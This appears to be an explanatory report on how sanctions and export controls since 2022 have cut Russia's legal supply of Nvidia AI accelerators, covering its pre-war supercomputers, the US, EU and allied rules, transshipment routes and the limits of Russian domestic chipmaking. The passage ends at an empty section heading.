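# Russia's access to AI compute under sanctions

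## AI computing hardware and Russia's supply before 2022

Since February 2022, Western sanctions and export controls have banned the sale to Russia of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Russia cannot make these chips itself. Some have still arrived through trading companies in India, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and elsewhere, and Russian firms have also turned to Chinese chips and to computing power abroad. Russia's access to AI compute, the computing power available for training and running models, matters for its AI industry and for its war in Ukraine, because imported hardware has military uses. Before the war, Russian companies bought accelerators openly, almost all from the American company Nvidia.

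### From one chip to a cluster

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, consist mostly of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them in parallel. An ordinary server processor (CPU) has a few dozen powerful cores, which suits work that must happen in order. An accelerator has tens of thousands of smaller cores, according to *Business*, the opening part of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2026.

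Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia introduced in 1999 for video games. In 2006 the company released CUDA, software that lets programmers use GPUs for other kinds of calculation, and in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest after training on Nvidia GPUs. More than 7.5 million developers now use CUDA. A buyer who loses access to Nvidia therefore has to find other chips and adapt software to them.

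An AI server usually holds eight accelerators. An early example, the DGX-1, has eight V100 accelerators and two Intel CPUs in a 61-kilogram box that draws 3.5 kilowatts, according to a data sheet that Nvidia (2018) published in Russian. The server's peak speed is one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

A cluster is many such servers connected by a fast network. Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Texas has a small one. SMU's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* lists 20 servers, each with eight A100 accelerators (the generation after the V100) and ten 200-gigabit-per-second links that use InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. "SuperPOD" is Nvidia's name for a ready-made cluster of at least 20 servers, which cost $7 million to $60 million in 2021 (AIwire, 2021). Clusters have since grown much larger. Nvidia now sells liquid-cooled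 systems of 72 accelerators each, and its customers can join hundreds of thousands of accelerators into what works as a single computer.

### Training a model and running it

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a short word or part of one), and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over billions of tokens. A common approximation is that training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes 6*ND* FLOP.

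Training a fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. One DGX-1, sustaining 40% of its peak speed, would need almost a year. A cluster 150 times as fast would finish in a little over two days, but only if its network were fast enough, because accelerators that train a model together constantly exchange corrections and have to wait for the slowest one. A thousand accelerators in one hall are therefore more useful for training than the same thousand spread over a hundred offices.

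Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less compute than training it, about 2*N* FLOP per token. A 500-token reply from the same model takes 10¹³ FLOP, roughly a billionth of the compute used in training. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 20 gigabytes, so it fits in the memory of a single A100, which has 40 or 80 gigabytes. A country short of accelerators can therefore run models it could not have trained.

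Training and inference both now require more computing power. AI computing power has grown exponentially since 2012, according to the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Inference used to need relatively little, but a good share of recent progress has come from letting models use more computing power on each answer. The law blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces the report's description of this "inference-time scaling". Serving many users or running long chains of reasoning can keep a large cluster busy without any training.

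### The supply chain of an accelerator

Most of Russia's pre-war AI machines contained Nvidia's A100 chip. Nvidia designed the A100 in California but owns no chip factories, so it relies on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. It mainly uses TSMC in Taiwan, but also Samsung in South Korea. TSMC prints the A100's circuits on silicon wafers at a process node, or manufacturing generation, that Russian plants cannot match.

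The processor also needs fast memory, because an accelerator has to read through the model's parameters to produce each token and would otherwise sit idle most of the time. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The largest accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, with chips stacked beside the processor. A packaging process called CoWoS joins processor and memory on a common base. Contract manufacturers, among them Hon Hai and Wistron of Taiwan, assemble and test the product. AMD, the closest American competitor, also designs accelerators and relies on TSMC to make them. Its accelerators were rare in large systems in 2021. TOP500's *Highlights* (2021), a commentary on that November's ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, reported 43 machines with Nvidia's A100 generation and none with AMD's Instinct accelerators.

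Next, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the accelerators into complete machines, which they may sell to the user or to another company. The full TOP500 (2021) ranking includes examples of both. The Italian oil company Eni ran Nvidia accelerators in servers that Dell built and supplied. Petrobras in Brazil ran them in servers that Supermicro built and the French company Bull supplied. Those accelerators passed from Nvidia to Supermicro to Bull before reaching Petrobras, all through ordinary, lawful trade.

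Nvidia often does not sell to the final user. Its direct customers include distributors and contract manufacturers, according to its *Segment Information*. Nvidia estimates that users in the United States and Europe ultimately accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan. It has to estimate this because a chip's designer does not automatically know where the chip ends up.

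Governments can step in at almost any link, and Nvidia's annual report is a fair catalogue of the ways in which Washington has done so:

- It has restricted the equipment, software and know-how for making chips, which keeps a country from building its own supply.
- It has required licences for particular accelerators. The August 2022 rule for China and Russia named the A100 and its successor, the H100, and covered any board or complete system that contains them.
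- For China and several other countries it has set limits by performance, including total processing speed and the bandwidth of memory and of the links between chips.
- It has looked past the delivery address to the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company.
- It has made physical inspection in the United States a condition of sale, in a 2026 licence for certain shipments to China.

These powers are strongest near the start of the supply chain, where there are two or three foundries and three memory makers to supervise. They weaken after the server leaves the factory, because a finished server needs nothing more from TSMC or SK Hynix. It may also be resold several times, and each seller has to trust what its buyer says.

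### Russia's supercomputers on the eve of the war

Russia's data-centre sector had been growing by 10–12% a year when Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *In conflict*. The TOP500 list of November 2021 is the best public record of Russia's AI hardware at the time. It contained seven Russian machines, and three companies had built six of them largely for AI: Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine; Sber, the country's largest bank, which is majority state-owned; and the telecommunications company MTS.

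| Machine | Owner | Nvidia accelerators | Speed in the ranking test (petaflops) | Rank, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100 | 21.53 | 19 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100 | 16.02 | 36 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100 | 12.81 | 40 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | about 792 A100 | 11.95 | 43 |
| Christofari | Sber | about 1,200 V100 | 6.67 | 72 |
| Grom | MTS | about 160 A100 | 2.26 | 294 |

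Three of the accelerator counts come from published sources, and the other three are less certain because they are inferred. Chervonenkis's count comes from Yandex's *Supercomputers*, and those of its two sister machines come from ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) and *Lyapunov* (2021), entries in a catalogue supported by the Moscow city government. The other three are inferred from the "cores" column of the ranking, which adds up CPU cores and the main processing blocks of each GPU. A typical server with eight A100s counts as 992 cores. Dividing Galushkin's total by 992 gives exactly the 136 servers listed in the catalogue. The same division gives 99 servers for Christofari Neo and 20 for Grom, and a similar calculation gives 75 servers of 16 accelerators each for the first Christofari. For Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, the method gives four or five servers too few, perhaps because some were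 not used in the test, so the inferred counts could be slightly low. Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo* reports "more than 700" accelerators for that machine, which is consistent with the inferred count.

Sber had started first, opening Christofari to paying users in December 2019, when the machine ranked 29th in the world. Two years later it presented Christofari Neo, because demand from inside and outside the bank had exceeded expectations. Sber described the new machine as suitable for both training and inference of transformer models, the type behind today's chatbots. It planned to open the machine to cloud customers on 1 December 2021 (ICT.Moscow, *Sberbank Presents its Second Supercomputer Christofari Neo*, 2021), twelve weeks before the invasion.

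In November 2021, Sber's chief technology officer, David Rafalovsky, told Reuters that capital was no constraint and that the bank's main technological difficulty was attracting talent. The report, published in Cyprus Mail as *Russia's Sberbank enhancing AI offering, unveils second supercomputer* (2021), contains no mention of trouble getting chips, which suggests that the supply seemed fairly secure at the time.

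Yandex used its three machines for its own products, including search, a voice assistant and film translation. It went further than Sber in designing hardware and built its own servers for Chervonenkis and Galushkin, though it based them on an Nvidia design. ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis* credits Nvidia's HGX A100 architecture with letting Yandex enlarge the cluster and train its largest models about twice as fast as on a standard one. Lyapunov used servers from the Chinese maker Inspur, also with Nvidia accelerators.

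MTS's Grom was much smaller, a SuperPOD that was apparently the minimum size. It entered the ranking at about 240th place, and MTS planned to use it for its own development and rent out capacity through its cloud, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Russian telco MTS reveals Grom supercomputer*. Within months, by November 2021, newer machines elsewhere had pushed it down to 294th.

Together the six machines had roughly 5,900 accelerators and a speed of 71 petaflops. That is about the speed of one American machine, Perlmutter, which ranked fifth, and a sixth of the speed of Japan's Fugaku, which ranked first. Russia had nevertheless climbed from 11th to 8th among countries by total listed performance, according to *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021), from the Russian software association RUSSOFT.

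However, the ranking is an imperfect measure of AI compute. Its test involves solving a large system of equations with high-precision numbers, while AI models mostly use lower-precision numbers, which accelerators process much faster. Christofari scored 6.67 petaflops on the test, but Nvidia rated the DGX-2 servers in it at two petaflops each for AI work. Its 75 servers therefore total 150 petaflops, over twenty times the score. This is the cluster in the training example above, which would train the 10-billion-parameter model in a little over two days. Entry in the ranking is also voluntary, so it would omit any Russian cluster whose owner chose not to take part. The 2021 list lacked several Chinese machines that were reportedly far faster than most of those on it.

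All of these machines have since fallen in the rankings because the rest of the world kept buying faster ones. Galushkin fell from 36th in 2021 to 134th in the June 2026 list of TOP500 (2026), and Sber's better machine fell from 43rd to 125th by June 2025, according to TOP500's *SberCloud*.

### A dependence older than the sanctions

These purchases were made openly. The ranking lists Nvidia as the manufacturer of both Christofari machines, and TOP500 lists it as the manufacturer of Grom. Nvidia shares the credit with Yandex or Inspur for the other three. In April 2021, Nvidia advertised MTS as a SuperPOD customer alongside Sony and the Korean internet company Naver in a release carried by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, *NVIDIA Announces New DGX SuperPOD, the First Cloud-Native, Multi-Tenant Supercomputer*.

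The trade was probably larger than the list of supercomputers suggests. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia outlook weighed down by macro issues* reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated in May 2022 that losing sales to Russia would cost the company $100 million of data-centre revenue in a single quarter. At the 2021 starting price of a SuperPOD, that sum would buy about 14 clusters with more than 2,200 accelerators in total, well over a third of the number in all six listed machines. This conversion is rough because data-centre revenue also includes network equipment and cheaper cards, and the $100 million is a forecast. Nvidia could bear the loss, since it was less than 3% of the $3.75 billion its data-centre business had taken in during the latest quarter, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022).

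All seven Russian supercomputers on the November 2021 list depended on legally bought accelerators from one American company, Nvidia. Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2 used older models, and Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reports that all of the university's earlier supercomputers had used Nvidia hardware. The CPUs in the seven machines came from AMD or Intel, and Yandex's network switches came from Mellanox, which Nvidia had acquired in 2020.

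## The sanctions and export controls that ended legal supply

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Commerce Department banned unlicensed sales of the kind that had equipped Yandex, Sber and MTS. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan imposed their own controls within weeks. The American rule matters most for AI hardware because it also covers goods made abroad with American technology, which include nearly every accelerator on the market.

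### The American licence requirement

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods rather than people. An item that is "subject to the EAR" may need a licence when someone exports it from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country. BIS puts the more sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, which has ten numbered categories, including electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4). Goods that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and usually don't need a licence.

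The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), the rule of 24 February, imposed a licence requirement for Russia on everything in categories 3 to 9. BIS later added categories 0 to 2, which brought in certain composite materials, pumps and simpler machine tools, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions for Russia and Belarus Expanded*. The February rule was the important one for AI hardware. Until then, an A100 could go to a civilian buyer in Moscow without a licence, because BIS reserved its strictest controls for a few products at the top of each category. From 24 February, every listed chip and computer needed a licence, including models several generations old.

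BIS almost never grants such a licence. The current text of *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets a "policy of denial", under which officials refuse an application unless it falls under a listed exception. They judge some applications case by case, including those for flight safety, humanitarian needs, cooperation in space, and the Russian subsidiaries of American and allied companies. A Russian bank or search company that wants a training cluster fits none of these categories. A few exemptions need no application, but they cover such things as journalists' equipment, personal baggage and consumer communications devices.

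The ban then spread to ordinary goods. In March 2022 the Washington think tank CNAS described the new rules as generally intended to let purely commercial goods through while stopping even low-level technology with possible military uses. BIS gave up most of that distinction over the next fifteen months. BakerHostetler's *Current State of BIS Export Controls* (2023) explains that BIS began listing EAR99 goods, which are not on the Commerce Control List, by customs code. In May 2023 it extended its list of industrial goods to whole chapters of the customs tariff, including those for computers and electrical machinery. A power supply or server chassis too simple for the Commerce Control List therefore also needs a licence.

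### The foreign direct product rule

TSMC makes the A100 and H100 in Taiwan, so a control that applied only to goods leaving the United States would not have covered them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which places a foreign-made item under American regulations if American technology or software directly produced it. The original version dates from May 1959, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items*. There are now about ten versions, each covering its own set of goods and destinations.

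Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's published text, the Russia version of the foreign direct product rule applies to an item only if it meets both a product test and a destination test.

An item can meet the product test if it is the direct product of American technology or software on the Commerce Control List. It can also meet the test if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or from a plant where even one essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. In either case, the item must also be on the Commerce Control List or one of two supplementary lists.

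The destination test is met if the seller has "knowledge" that the item is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or will be built into listed equipment going there. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the test simply by not asking.

Nvidia's accelerators meet the product test in several ways. Engineers design them with American software, and TSMC makes them with American machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of each chip. The same is true of AMD's accelerators and most advanced chips from any designer, so a buyer cannot escape the rule simply by choosing a supplier outside the United States.

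The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the Russian version of the foreign direct product rule in steps. In May 2022 it still covered only goods "not designated EAR99", according to the bureau's answers to exporters' questions, *Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022). A new Supplement 7 then added ordinary goods by customs code. ArentFox Schiff's *What You Need to Know about the New Russia/Belarus Sanctions, Export Controls* lists processing units and processors among the supplement's first entries. In April 2024 BIS added 39 more codes, including 8471.80, a code for computer units that often covers graphics cards, according to JD Supra's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024).

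A second version applies to particular buyers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marks with a footnote on its Entity List of restricted companies. It first covered Russian and Belarusian military users. In August 2024 BIS extended it to procurement entities, meaning companies that pose a significant risk of supplying the Russian or Belarusian defence industry or intelligence services. Officials refuse every licence application under this version, without the exceptions that apply elsewhere.

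A third version, for advanced computing, does not depend on Russia at all:

| Version of the rule | Foreign-made goods covered | What brings them under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | Everything on the Commerce Control List, plus goods on two supplementary lists | Knowledge that they are going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into listed equipment that is |
| Military users and procurement entities | Any goods | Knowledge that a marked entity is a party to the deal, or that the goods will go into its products |
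| Advanced computing | Advanced AI chips, and the boards and computers that contain them | Shipment to any destination in the world |

The US government calls the countries that have adopted similar controls the Global Export Control Coalition. Goods shipped from a member country are exempt from the licence requirements of the two Russian versions, because that country's own law is supposed to stop them. The exemption means that a German or Japanese exporter doesn't have to ask two governments for the same permission, but also that the ban on these shipments depends on the member's own enforcement.

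### The separate controls on AI chips

American controls specifically on AI chips came later and mainly targeted China. In October 2022, after the August licence requirement for the A100 and H100, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a general rule on advanced computing chips and computers that contain them.

In its October 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified these controls on the grounds that such chips are used to develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. The revision also changed how BIS decides which chips to control. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations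 per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the principal threshold of 4,800. The H100 scores about 15,800, and the older V100, the accelerator in Sber's first Christofari, scores 2,000.

The difference between these scores has little practical effect on sales to Russia. The February 2022 rule already required a licence for all three chips, and it also covers the small embedded modules that go into drones, which fall far below the AI threshold. The AI controls added a second prohibition.

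The chip controls mattered more for the countries that chips passed through on their way to Russia than for Russia itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table comparing versions of the rules, shows that by August 2024 the advanced computing rule covered shipments to the country groups BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some close partners. These groups include Russia, Kazakhstan, Armenia and the United Arab Emirates, so a dealer in any of them needed an American licence even to receive an H100. India and Malaysia were outside the groups, so a dealer there could buy the same chip freely and would break American law only by sending it on.

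### The European Union, Britain, Japan and Taiwan

The European ban is in Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014. The EU adopted the regulation after Russia annexed Crimea, and greatly expanded it on 25 February 2022. Article 2 forbids the sale, supply or export to Russia of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Article 2a does the same for other goods that might strengthen Russia's armed forces or technology. Annex VII lists these goods, with one category for electronics, including microprocessors, and another for computers, so the ban covers both chips and the servers that contain them. Annex XXIII adds industrial goods by customs code.

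Both articles prohibit direct and indirect sales of goods of any origin, and they also cover technical assistance. But the regulation binds people and companies rather than goods. It applies on EU territory, to EU citizens and companies anywhere, and to business done at least partly in the EU. If a French distributor sells a server in good faith to a trader in Central Asia, EU law does not normally apply to the trader, although American law would.

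Since March 2024, Article 12g of the EU's sanctions regulation has required exporters of certain goods, including the most sought-after electronics, to forbid their foreign customers by contract to re-export them to Russia. Sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt. A customer who breaks the contract is liable to the seller, which is a much weaker deterrent than prosecution.

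The UK amended its Russia regulations on 1 March 2022 to ban exports of dual-use goods and "critical-industry" goods, a class that includes electronics and computers. Many of the measures had been public for days, as Covington's *US, UK, and EU Impose Additional Sanctions and Export Controls* (2022) notes. Japan's restrictions on semiconductors and computers took effect on 18 March. In April, Taiwan published a list of 57 types of high-tech goods that exporters could no longer send to Russia without a permit. Taiwan's decision was especially important because TSMC ships its wafers from there and no other country could have replaced them.

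### The common high priority list

With thousands of products under export controls, customs officers and banks needed to know which ones to look for. The US, EU, UK and Japan therefore drew up a common high priority list of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The list uses six-digit codes from the Harmonized System, the international classification that traders use on customs declarations. It had 45 codes in September 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023), and 50 by February 2024.

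Most of the main parts of an AI cluster are on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), which is the source of the codes and tiers below. The list does not name graphics cards or servers, so the codes given for those two products follow common customs practice.

| Goods | Customs code | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, including GPU chips not yet on a board | 8542.31 | 1 |
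| Memory chips | 8542.32 | 1 |
| Network switches and routers | 8517.62 | 2 |
| Servers | 8471.50 | 3.A |
| Graphics cards, in many cases | 8471.80 | 4.A |

The list grew out of the war, so its ranking looks odd to anyone interested in AI. An accelerator server worth several hundred thousand dollars is in a lower tier than a tantalum capacitor, and graphics cards share tier 4.A with oscilloscopes and chip-making machines. Tier 1 contains goods that are critical to Russian precision-guided weapons, that Russia does not make and that few companies anywhere supply. Investigators kept finding capacitors and small processors in missiles and drones, which do not carry data-centre servers. Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items*, which reproduces the EU version, describes the goods as involved in Russian weapons systems and gives the Kalibr cruise missile as an example.

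The ban extends beyond the list. Some customs offices classify a graphics card as a computer part under code 8473.30, which is not one of the 50 listed codes, but an accelerator needs an American licence for export to Russia whichever code is used. The list mainly affects how closely officials and banks examine a shipment.

Trade totals by customs code reveal very little about AI compute. Code 8471.50 covers both a machine with eight H100s and an ordinary web server with no accelerator. Code 8542.31 covers everything from GPUs to washing machine controllers. To count accelerators, researchers need individual customs records with a model name in the description.

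### A server assembled in Malaysia

Suppose a contract manufacturer in Malaysia assembles a server with eight H100s and sells it to a trading company in a country without sanctions on Russia. The trading company then resells it to a customer in Moscow. No American company is a party to either sale, and the server has never been in the United States.

The server is nevertheless subject to American regulations. The advanced computing version of the direct product rule covers computers of this class regardless of destination, so it applies whether or not the server is going to Russia. The Malaysian plant that made the server may use no American equipment, but the chips inside came from TSMC, and the rule separately covers chips that will go into a computer.

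A sale can be subject to the regulations and still be legal. Under BIS rules, whether it needs a licence depends on the goods, the destination and the buyer. The first sale may well not need a licence, depending on the trading company's country. The second needs one because the Russia section of the regulations requires a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List, and BIS would refuse it. The exemption for partner countries does not apply, because neither Malaysia nor the trading company's country belongs to the coalition.

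The trading company, a foreign business operating outside the United States, must obtain that licence. Nvidia and the Malaysian manufacturer share the liability if they knew where the server was going, but have broken no rule if they neither knew nor had strong reason to suspect it. The trading company risks prosecution in the United States, though American officials can seldom arrest anyone in a country that does not cooperate. More often, the United States blacklists the company, which cuts it off from American goods or from the dollar.

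The trading company may not have broken any law in its own country. The UN Security Council, where Russia holds a veto, has imposed no sanctions on Russia, so a government that recognises only UN sanctions has none to enforce against it. India broadly takes this position. The company could still break local law by lying on a customs form or ignoring a domestic permit system for dual-use goods. Malaysia has such a system, and in July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. But that permit applies to the first sale, and Malaysian officials see only the destination the exporter declares.

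Russian law does not prevent a sale like this one either. In 2022 Russia legalised parallel imports, which are made without the brand owner's consent, for a long list of goods. The sale is smuggling in that it breaches the export law governing the server, but the server may pass openly through two customs offices with accurate paperwork. Much of the published evidence about chips reaching Russia exists because goods can pass through customs openly.

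### The companies leave

The large suppliers stopped selling within about two weeks of the invasion. TSMC announced in the last days of February that it would comply fully with the new export rules. Dell suspended its Russian sales at about the same time. On 3 March Intel announced that it had halted all shipments to customers in Russia and Belarus. AMD and Nvidia confirmed in early March that they had also stopped selling there.

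Closing the local offices took longer. Intel, which had about 1,200 employees in Russia, suspended its remaining business operations on 5 April. Dell shut its offices in mid-August. Nvidia kept its staff on for several months and announced in October 2022 that it was closing its Russian business. By then it had already told investors that it had no customers in the country, and it had no direct Russian sales when the August licence requirement was introduced.

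The exits also ended normal support. Honouring a server warranty means sending replacement parts, and each part that crosses the border is a new export. The eCFR text lists the only standing exemptions from the Russian licence requirement, and the general exemption for servicing and replacement parts is not among them. A Russian owner of a failed A100 can no longer get a new one from Nvidia or Dell, and has to buy a replacement through an intermediary or take one from another machine. The European ban on technical assistance also bars EU companies from repairing listed equipment for Russian customers.

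The rules are less clear for software. The American exemption for updates covers civilian users in Russia that are wholly owned by American or allied companies, or by joint ventures between them, which excludes Yandex, Sber and MTS. However, software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction counts as "published" and is generally outside the regulations. Open-source tools for building neural networks qualify, so Russian programmers can download them. Nvidia's drivers and much of its CUDA software are free to download, but their licences limit redistribution, so it is unclear whether they qualify.

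The sanctions and export controls did not switch off the machines Russia already had. An installed accelerator does not normally need the manufacturer's permission to run, and a driver that worked in 2022 still works with the same chip. But these machines become less useful over time as parts wear out and new AI software stops supporting old drivers.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The basic American ban is unchanged. As of July 2026, the Russia section of the regulations had not been amended since November 2024, and the main chip rule issued since then does not change it.

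The rules for countries through which chips might reach Russia have changed. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for trusted countries. Every large shipment to a possible transit country would therefore have left a record with BIS. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal or replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the next eighteen months as a time of uncertainty about which parts still applied.

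That period ended on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, restores the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds one for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. The rule also restricts data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries, including Russia.

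The new rule would affect the Malaysian server earlier, because a Malaysian buyer without an American parent now generally needs a licence to receive such a machine. An older exception for manufacturing remains in place and may cover chips that arrive only for assembly. The advanced computing rule also still applies worldwide, so the server remains under American regulations wherever it goes next. India is not among the five added countries. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the details could still change.

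In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. The change affects Russia only indirectly. More American chips can now enter China lawfully, but each needs a further licence before it can go on to Russia.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a foreign subsidiary of a listed Russian company does not automatically come under its parent's restrictions, which makes it easier to sell to. Sending the goods on to Russia still requires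 a licence.

The European ban lapses unless EU governments vote unanimously every six months to renew the economic sanctions, so a single member state could end it. The Russia section of the US rules stays in force until BIS or Congress changes it.

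## Why Russia does not make its own AI accelerators

Russia can no longer buy AI accelerators legally. It could in principle make its own, and its government has published several plans for the factories and machines this would take. Russia's most advanced commercial plant, Mikron, makes chips at the 90 nm process node, which leading foundries reached in about 2004. TSMC makes the A100 at 7 nm and the H100 on a version of its 5 nm process. These labels still show the order of the generations, though they stopped measuring any part of a chip long ago. TSMC's 5 nm process came eight generations after its 90 nm process.

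A finer node would not be enough for Russia to make accelerators, because the country is also short of factories where most of the chips on each wafer work, very fast memory, technology for joining that memory to the processor, software that can lay out tens of billions of transistors, and extremely pure materials.

### Lithography

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and focuses the image on a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The factory etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for dozens of layers. The narrowest line the machine can print is roughly *k* × wavelength ÷ NA. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses, and *k* is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.3 with great effort. With typical values, the formula gives:

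| Light | Wavelength | NA | *k* | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp, used in the 1990s | 365 nm | 0.6 | 0.57 | about 350 nm |
| Argon fluoride laser, with water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm |

TSMC made the A100 with 193 nm light, printing the finest layers in several passes. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most demanding layers of the H100. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to Russia.

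Russia's own lithography machine, which belongs in the first row of the table, prints 350 nm lines, the size Intel used for its Pentium processors in the mid-1990s. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), in the town on the edge of Moscow where much of the Russian chip industry is based, developed it with the Belarusian company Planar. ZNTC has begun selling the machine, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production*, which draws on a 2026 interview with its chief executive, Anatoly Kovalev.

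The machine is too coarse for the main work of Russia's two established chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, which operate between 250 and 90 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* suggests that they might use it for non-critical layers, since a chip's upper wiring is much wider than its transistors. The machine exposes an area of 22 × 22 mm (484 mm²) at a time, which is smaller than an H100 (814 mm²).

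ZNTC's next machine is meant to reach 130 nm. The centre expected to finish developing it in 2026 and now plans to start production in 2027. heise's *Chip production* gave 2027 or 2028 as the likely date of first use and compared the technology to that of the early 2000s. ZNTC is also developing a 150 nm electron-beam machine, which draws patterns directly on the wafer. That method suits masks and small batches but is far too slow for mass production.

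Russian chip factories rely on old ASML equipment, mainly the PAS 5500 series, which Tom's Hardware describes as smuggled. Heise, citing Dutch media, reports that some of it came through China.

### Factories and yield

Mikron, in Zelenograd, makes chips on 200 mm wafers, while the leading foundries use 300 mm wafers, which have more than twice the area. Sources disagree about its finest process. Tom's Hardware's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry* lists 65 nm for Russian chipmakers, but the same outlet's article on the Zelenograd machine and heise both give 90 nm. None of the three reports a production volume for 65 nm. Mikron may well have a 65 nm process that works only in small batches, which would be of little use for supplying data centres.

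Angstrem's history shows how hard it is to move to more advanced processes, even with foreign machines. An offshoot, Angstrem-T, bought used production equipment from AMD and went bankrupt. Another company, NM-Tech, is now rebuilding the site as Fab-200, Russia's largest new chip plant, with a credit line of 116.4 billion roubles (roughly $1.5 billion) that the state development bank VEB.RF opened in 2023. *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* (Dexter, 2026), a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company expects to reach full capacity of 15,000 wafers a month in 2028. The plant will work at 250 and 130 nm, and a 90 nm process that would bring it level with Mikron is still in development.

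The age of the equipment also affects yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, describes a slide that a manager at Element, the group that owns Mikron, presented at an industry forum. The slide dates 43% of the group's chipmaking equipment to before 1990, 15% to the 1990s and only 4% to 2020 or later, and gives no year for 27%. Experts told CNews that such equipment has a useful life of about 20 years, and that wear directly lowers yield because sanctions have cut off spare parts and service.

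Element replied that a machine's year of manufacture reflects the process it serves and doesn't indicate its condition. The oldest machines work on small wafers with features of a micron (1,000 nm) or more, and nobody mass-produces new equipment for these. The newest machines are on the 200 mm lines. This is a reasonable defence of the average age, but it doesn't solve the problem of spare parts. That problem is worse for accelerators than for almost any other product because they are such large chips.

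### An H100 at 65 nanometres

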